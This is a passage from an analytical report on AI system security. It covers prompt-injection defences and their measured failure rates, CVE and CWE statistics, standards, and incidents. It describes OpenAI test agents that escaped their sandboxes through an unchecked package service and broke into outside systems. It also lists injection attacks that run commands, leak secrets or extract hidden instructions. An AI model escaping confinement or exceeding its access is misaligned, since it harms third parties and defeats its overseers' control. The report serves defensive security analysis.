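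These exclusions are reasonable, because a false entry in a form causes the same problem for a written program. But the exclusions make "no successful injections" a narrower result than it sounds. Banks already have remedies for false information, such as calling the customer back on a known number, and the assistant needs them too.

### Why harden the model as well?

Outside rules can't catch a lie in a permitted field or bad advice in a permitted email, so the bank also benefits from a model that is hard to fool. The effects of the two protections multiply. Suppose the monitor limits each refund to £100 and a criminal sends 1,000 emails that each try to get a refund. The bank loses £100,000 if the model falls for every email, but only about £1,000 if it falls for 1% of them.

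Recent models do resist familiar attacks well. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 36.1% of injections worked on GPT-4.1 without CaMeL, but only 1.5% worked on Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 on GPT-5.5. They caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might well succeed. (Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the benchmark looked to it like an attack.)

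*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows why the caution is justified. None of the known attacks it tested worked on a recent model, but 17.5% of newly generated ones did. With CaMeL, 2.5% of the new attacks worked and the model completed 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, 7.5% worked and the model completed 90%. Many companies would choose PromptArmor, and they might be right for an assistant that only summarises newsletters. But if an assistant pays refunds, letting through 7.5% of today's attacks gives a persistent attacker plenty of chances.

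Another argument is that outside controls will fail against capable models, because an agent may find a way around its confinement by itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this seriously because of an incident at OpenAI in 2026. During internal tests with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents were supposed to run in separate sandboxes without open internet access. They found that a shared service for downloading software packages would make outside requests for them and could carry messages between sandboxes. While trying to complete their test tasks, and with no attacker directing them, they broke into systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

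The paper replies that the confinement had holes that the old principles describe. The package service was a route that nobody checked, and it gave the agents more access than downloading packages required. That diagnosis is fair, but the people who built the sandboxes presumably knew the principles. A monitor is a program, often a large one, and the agent it confines can now search it for flaws. The bank's best protection is probably a small monitor with few exceptions, around a model that rarely tries to get past it.

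### Standards and legal duties

The European standards body ETSI issued baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification in April 2025, and announced a full European standard based on them, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard sets out 13 principles that run from design to disposal. Under the standard, organisations should, among other things, assess AI-specific threats, keep track of their models, data and prompts, test before release, and monitor behaviour afterwards. They should also give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems (least privilege). The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

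Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. This list covers infection, manipulation and exfiltration. The article doesn't prescribe a reference monitor or any other design. A model the bank uses to judge people's creditworthiness would count as high-risk, but the complaints assistant probably would not.

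The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

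## How much of the recorded harm comes from the new weaknesses?

A bank with a fixed security budget can spend it on hiring people who know how to attack models, or on patching servers and tightening access rights. The better choice depends partly on how attackers actually get into AI systems. Security specialists disagree about this, and most of the available figures count known flaws, not losses.

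### New discipline or ordinary software?

Adversa AI argued for a new discipline in its 2021 report. The company noted that pictures and sounds are hard to filter and that an AI system may behave differently under the same conditions. Researchers had found dozens of effective attacks but, in the company's judgement, almost no efficient defences. This view has good technical grounds. A scanner that checks version numbers won't find a backdoor in a file of weights, for example, and a bank with only conventional security staff might never look for one.

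Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA argued the opposite in their August 2023 statement *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They said that AI is a kind of software, so its makers have the same duty as other manufacturers to build security in from the start.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 position paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, supports this view with evidence from practice. The title refers to the gradient-based attacks on images described earlier. According to the paper, attackers mostly use simple tactics against systems that use machine learning, so security staff have given low priority to defending against the sophisticated attacks.

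Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products, reached a similar conclusion about gradients in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). In one of its examples, an AI application for processing video contained an outdated component with a well-known type of flaw. But the team also concluded that language models bring new risks, including prompt injection, so its experience doesn't fully support either side.

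The two sides are partly answering different questions. Adversa mainly looks at what an attacker could do and whether anyone could repair the flaw, while Apruzzese and colleagues look at what attackers choose to do. An attacker who has a stolen password, for example, has no reason to compute a gradient, even if a gradient-based attack would work well.

Natanzi and Tang take a middle position in their survey of language-model vulnerabilities. They include ordinary flaws only where a language model changes the route of the attack or its effect. Under their rule, SQL injection in the bank's surname search would count only if the assistant wrote the database command from a customer's question, or if untrusted text from the database ended up in the prompt.

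### What researchers chose to study

For its 2021 report, Adversa collected nearly 2,000 papers from the 2010s on attacking and defending models. By its count, 82.6% of the attacks were manipulation, 9.5% infection and 7.8% exfiltration. Adversarial examples alone made up 81.0%, membership inference 3.5%, backdoors 2.3% and copying a model 1.9%.

These shares reflect researchers' choices more than attackers' behavior. Images were the target in 60.8% of cases, and Adversa says this is because they are easier to attack and make convincing demonstrations. The survey covers only the learning algorithms and leaves out the hardware, servers and ordinary code around them, so it can't show whether those parts are a bigger or smaller problem. It also ends before language models became common, so it doesn't include prompt injection.

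The same report lists six real incidents, none of which involved a computed change to an input. Outsiders identified Netflix subscribers in rental data the company had released. Protesters in Hong Kong wore masks and make-up to avoid facial recognition, and Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay to post abuse. The other three had no attacker: Target inferred customers' pregnancies from their shopping, Teslas on Autopilot crashed, and a household robot from LG stopped responding during a demonstration. Six examples chosen as illustrations are weak evidence, but they fit Apruzzese's argument better than Adversa's percentages do.

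### AI products in the CVE list

The largest count of known AI-related flaws comes from the security company Trend Micro, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues. They searched 330,239 CVE records for keywords, then used a language model to judge whether each match was really about AI. This left 6,086 records from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,130 were from 2025, or 4.42% of all CVE records that year. The number of AI-related records grew by 34.6% from 2024, while CVE records as a whole grew by 17.9%.

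| Category | Records, 2018–2025 | Share of the 6,086 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors and other AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% |
| Language-model tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% |
| Software that serves and protects models | 876 | 14.4% |
| Data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% |
| Agents | 363 | 6.0% |
| AI supply chain | 114 | 1.9% |
| MCP servers, which connect models to tools | 102 | 1.7% |

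(Some records belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

Half of the records concern hardware and its supporting software, such as drivers, where the typical flaw is a memory error. A bug in a graphics driver is there whether the card trains a language model or runs a game, so such flaws are only loosely "AI-related". The number of records is growing faster for language-model software. Between 2024 and 2025, it rose from 419 to 756 for language-model tools and from 74 to 263 for agents.

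Girnus and colleagues also ranked the kinds of weakness. Cross-site scripting came first with 62 records, followed by code injection with 45, unsafe loading of stored data with 38 and operating-system command injection with 35. All of the top ten are familiar from ordinary software. However, only 664 of the 6,086 records had a usable CWE label, so the ranking leaves out the other 89%.

Changes from year to year partly reflect who is looking. The number of AI-related records jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google audited its own framework, TensorFlow. Trend Micro sells security products and has reason to make the problem sound large. It has less reason to make it sound ordinary, which makes the ranking of weaknesses more believable than the alarm about growth. (The report also gets one of its own figures wrong: it says that 26.2% of the flaws with a severity score are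 high or critical, but its table gives 48.9%. The lower figure is the share of all records, including those with no score.)

### One hundred advisories read by hand

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller set more closely in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They searched the security advisories on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found 295 from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related products. They excluded 35 about packages with little connection to language models and randomly selected 100 of the remaining 260. Two people independently read and labelled each one.

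The 295 advisories already had CWE labels, most often code injection (24), command injection (22) and unsafe loading of data (22). Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new kind of coding mistake. They took their own labels from a list of ten risks in language-model applications by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Of the 100 advisories, 44 involved the supply chain, 20 giving a model too much power to act, 18 prompt injection and 7 poisoning.

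The two sets of labels are consistent because a single attack can involve several flaws. Of the 18 advisories with prompt injection, ten also involved unsafe handling of the model's output. In a typical case, an attacker's text influences what the model passes to a tool, the surrounding software doesn't check it, and the tool runs it as a command. The CWE label "command injection" correctly describes the last step but leaves out how the attacker's text led to it.

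The choice of labelling scheme also skews the result. Most CWE entries describe mistakes in design and code, so a researcher who counts by CWE will mostly find those. OWASP's list classes a flaw in a downloaded component as a language-model risk, although any program can have one. The prompt injection figure is more informative, because it counts cases where two readers agreed that text acting on a model was part of the attack. With a sample of 100, the true share could easily be from about 12% to 27%. GitHub's advisories mainly cover packages that developers download, so the figure is weak evidence about hosted chatbots or flaws in model weights.

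### New entries in the catalogue of weaknesses

MITRE already had a CWE entry for adversarial examples, CWE-1039, and has since added more for language models. CWE-1426 applies when a product doesn't properly check the output of a generative model, which it can't directly control. CWE-1427, added in November 2024, covers prompt injection, where a product builds a prompt from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the user's text from the developer's instructions. Both entries place the mistake in the product that uses the model, so the product's developer has something to fix.

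In April 2026, MITRE grouped the weaknesses that matter most for AI products in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, which contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue. Four are specific to AI: the three above and CWE-1434, which covers badly chosen settings for running a model. The other 13 are general, such as path traversal and missing authorization. MITRE lists "excessive agency", one of OWASP's language-model risks, as another name for an old weakness, running with unnecessary privileges. None of the four AI-specific entries covers poisoned data, backdoors or model copying, so manipulation is the only one of Neelou's three kinds of attack with entries of its own.

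According to a note in the same grouping, many public reports of AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. The note also states that MITRE still has difficulty separating common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible.

Prompt injection is hard to fit into a catalogue of code weaknesses, as the advice on it shows. MITRE's *CWE-1427* classifies it as a kind of command injection and rates cleaning user input as a highly effective defence. In its first example, a program asks a chatbot to compare two weaknesses, and the user types in their numbers. A pattern that accepts only "CWE-" followed by digits stops an attacker from typing instructions instead. This is a good repair, but it works because the input didn't need to be free text. Complaints to the bank do, so the bank can't write such a pattern for them.

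The second example is a joke-telling agent with a secret code in its standing instructions. MITRE suggests adding an instruction not to reveal the code and says this significantly reduces the risk, which seems optimistic. It also suggests keeping the code out of the instructions, which is much better.

### Can a model's behaviour have a CVE?

A CVE record lists a product, the affected versions and often the version that fixes the flaw. If the bank's assistant follows one in every 200 injected instructions, it isn't obvious which version of which component is at fault, or how low the rate must fall for the flaw to count as fixed.

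One view is that a model's tendencies are a matter of safety or quality rather than security. OpenAI took this view in 2024, when Rehberger reported that a website could plant false memories in ChatGPT. But MITRE's note on the AI grouping says that most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. On this reading, behaviour learned in training could qualify as a weakness. The CVE Program, which runs the CVE list, published separate guidance on AI-related vulnerabilities in February 2025.

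Organisations now assign CVEs to products that rely on models. One record from November 2026 concerns Kiro Web, Amazon's online service for coding agents. An attacker could get an agent to repeat text that then ran commands in a customer's workspace. According to the record, the flaw mattered in combination with specific models, and its five examples include DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. But the record lists Kiro Web as the affected product, and Amazon repaired the service without any action from customers. Listing the product is a sensible compromise, because Amazon could change its own service much more easily than it could change other companies' models. However, this approach offers no obvious way to record a fault that affects every product built on the same model.

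### The records under CWE-1427

CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, runs a vulnerability database. In early December 2026, its page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 32 CVE records labelled as prompt injection. A similar page on a different site, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, listed 19 in mid-October, so the increase is only a rough indication. Even if all 32 records dated from 2026, they would be fewer than one in 3,000 of that year's CVE records.

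At least two of the 32 are probably clerical errors. IBM used the label for a flaw in its IBM i operating system, and Johnson Controls used it for an installer, but neither description involves a language model. In both cases, a program can load the wrong component because of where it looks for it. That weakness is CWE-427, so someone may have typed an extra digit.

Eight other records, published between 20 October and 25 November, do involve language models:

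| Product | What an attacker could do | What the surrounding software failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe-Trading | Run commands with full control of the machine | Restrict commands or ask for approval |
| LangAlpha | Run code and steal stored secrets | Restrict commands or ask for approval |
| Strands Agents Tools | Read passwords and keys | Stop a prompt from switching off the masking of secrets |
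| Kiro Web | Run commands in a customer's workspace | Handle mixed data and markup safely |
| Vikunja | Make a coding agent change files or run commands | Keep project titles out of the agent's instructions |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix | Insert instructions into a prompt | Keep untrusted data apart from trusted data |
| Lavish | Read local files and send prompts to an agent | Check who was making requests |
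| REMS | Make an assistant reveal its hidden instructions | The record names no other failure |

In most of these cases, the model's inability to separate instructions from data gives the attacker a way in, and a missing control in ordinary code makes the result serious. The order is reversed in Lavish, where the attacker reaches the agent through a server that doesn't check who is calling. Whether these flaws count as new or old therefore depends on which step you look at.

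The label also misses many cases. Scaling up from the 18 advisories in Shifat's sample of 100 gives about 47 in the full set of 260, which covers only GitHub and just over a year. CIRCL's page lists only 32 under the label from all sources, so many prompt injection flaws must be filed under other weaknesses or none. MITRE's guidance contributes to this by warning that indirect injection and jailbreaking may have a different root cause. VulnCheck still used the label for indirect injection in the records for Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha.

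CISA recorded no attacks using the eight flaws or the two mislabelled ones when it assessed them, generally within days of publication. Public demonstrations existed for four of them.

### Five incidents

Real incidents are better evidence, though there are fewer of them to compare. The eleven agent attacks described earlier don't count here because researchers staged them. These five involve AI products or companies:

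| Incident | How the attacker got in | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models on Hugging Face, found in February 2025 | Model files that run code when someone loads them | Ordinary |
| Theft of business data through the Drift chatbot, August 2025 | Stolen access tokens | Ordinary |
| Alleged copying of Claude, reported in 2026 | Paid queries from false accounts | New, with ordinary fraud |
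| Break-ins by OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | A package service that gave them an unchecked way out | Ordinary, with a new kind of attacker |
| Theft from Binance, October 2026 | Sham job interviews and a hijacked AI tool, among other steps | Mixed |

Drift is a sales chatbot that companies connected to their customer databases. The thieves used its access tokens to read the databases directly, so they didn't need to deceive its language model. The copying of Claude is the clearest case of a new weakness, although it was done through false accounts, which are an old trick. In the OpenAI case, the agents themselves exploited conventional flaws in the sandbox.

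The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, is by far the largest known loss of the five, at about $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's own investigation, the months of preparation included fake job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

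Segal's account can support either classification of the theft. Most of the operation was conventional, so better conventional security might have stopped it at several points. But an attack can depend on a single step, and counting the steps doesn't show whether the thieves could have succeeded without the tool. The theft is so large that the share of these dollar losses attributed to new weaknesses depends almost entirely on how it is classified.

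### Why the records are lopsided

Suppose a criminal uses prompt injection to get a £90 refund from the bank's assistant. The payment looks like any other refund, so the bank may never notice. If it does, it will probably record the loss as fraud. There will normally be no CVE record, because the assistant is the bank's private system. Break-ins with stolen passwords or malware are more likely to leave traces that investigators recognise, and data-protection laws often require companies to report them. The records therefore probably understate the harm from the new weaknesses, but we can't infer from this by how much.

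Commercial interests also affect the figures. Security firms like Adversa gain from a new discipline, and a supplier that classifies a report as a safety matter has one fewer security flaw to announce. The number of records also depends heavily on a few people. The same three people found the flaws in LangAlpha and another agent, MoviePilot, and Lasso Security published their findings. Without their work that autumn, CIRCL's list might have been noticeably shorter.

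### What experts expect

Expert opinion can take account of harm that the catalogues miss. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, one of which was vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them. They ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, people give anonymous ratings, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Experts judged the severity of only the risks they knew about, and 103 claimed expertise in AI system security.

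AI system security was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity. But the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions. Examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses (about 16 times the Binance theft). With those precautions, five risks stayed above 10%. AI system security was not one of them, so its figure must be between about 5% and 10%.

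These estimates are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for the survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. The experts judged finance to be highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems.

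The study can't show which weaknesses the experts had in mind, because its definition of AI system security covers development tools and hardware as well as the manipulation of models. An expert who feared prompt injection and one who feared unpatched servers would both have given the category a high rating.
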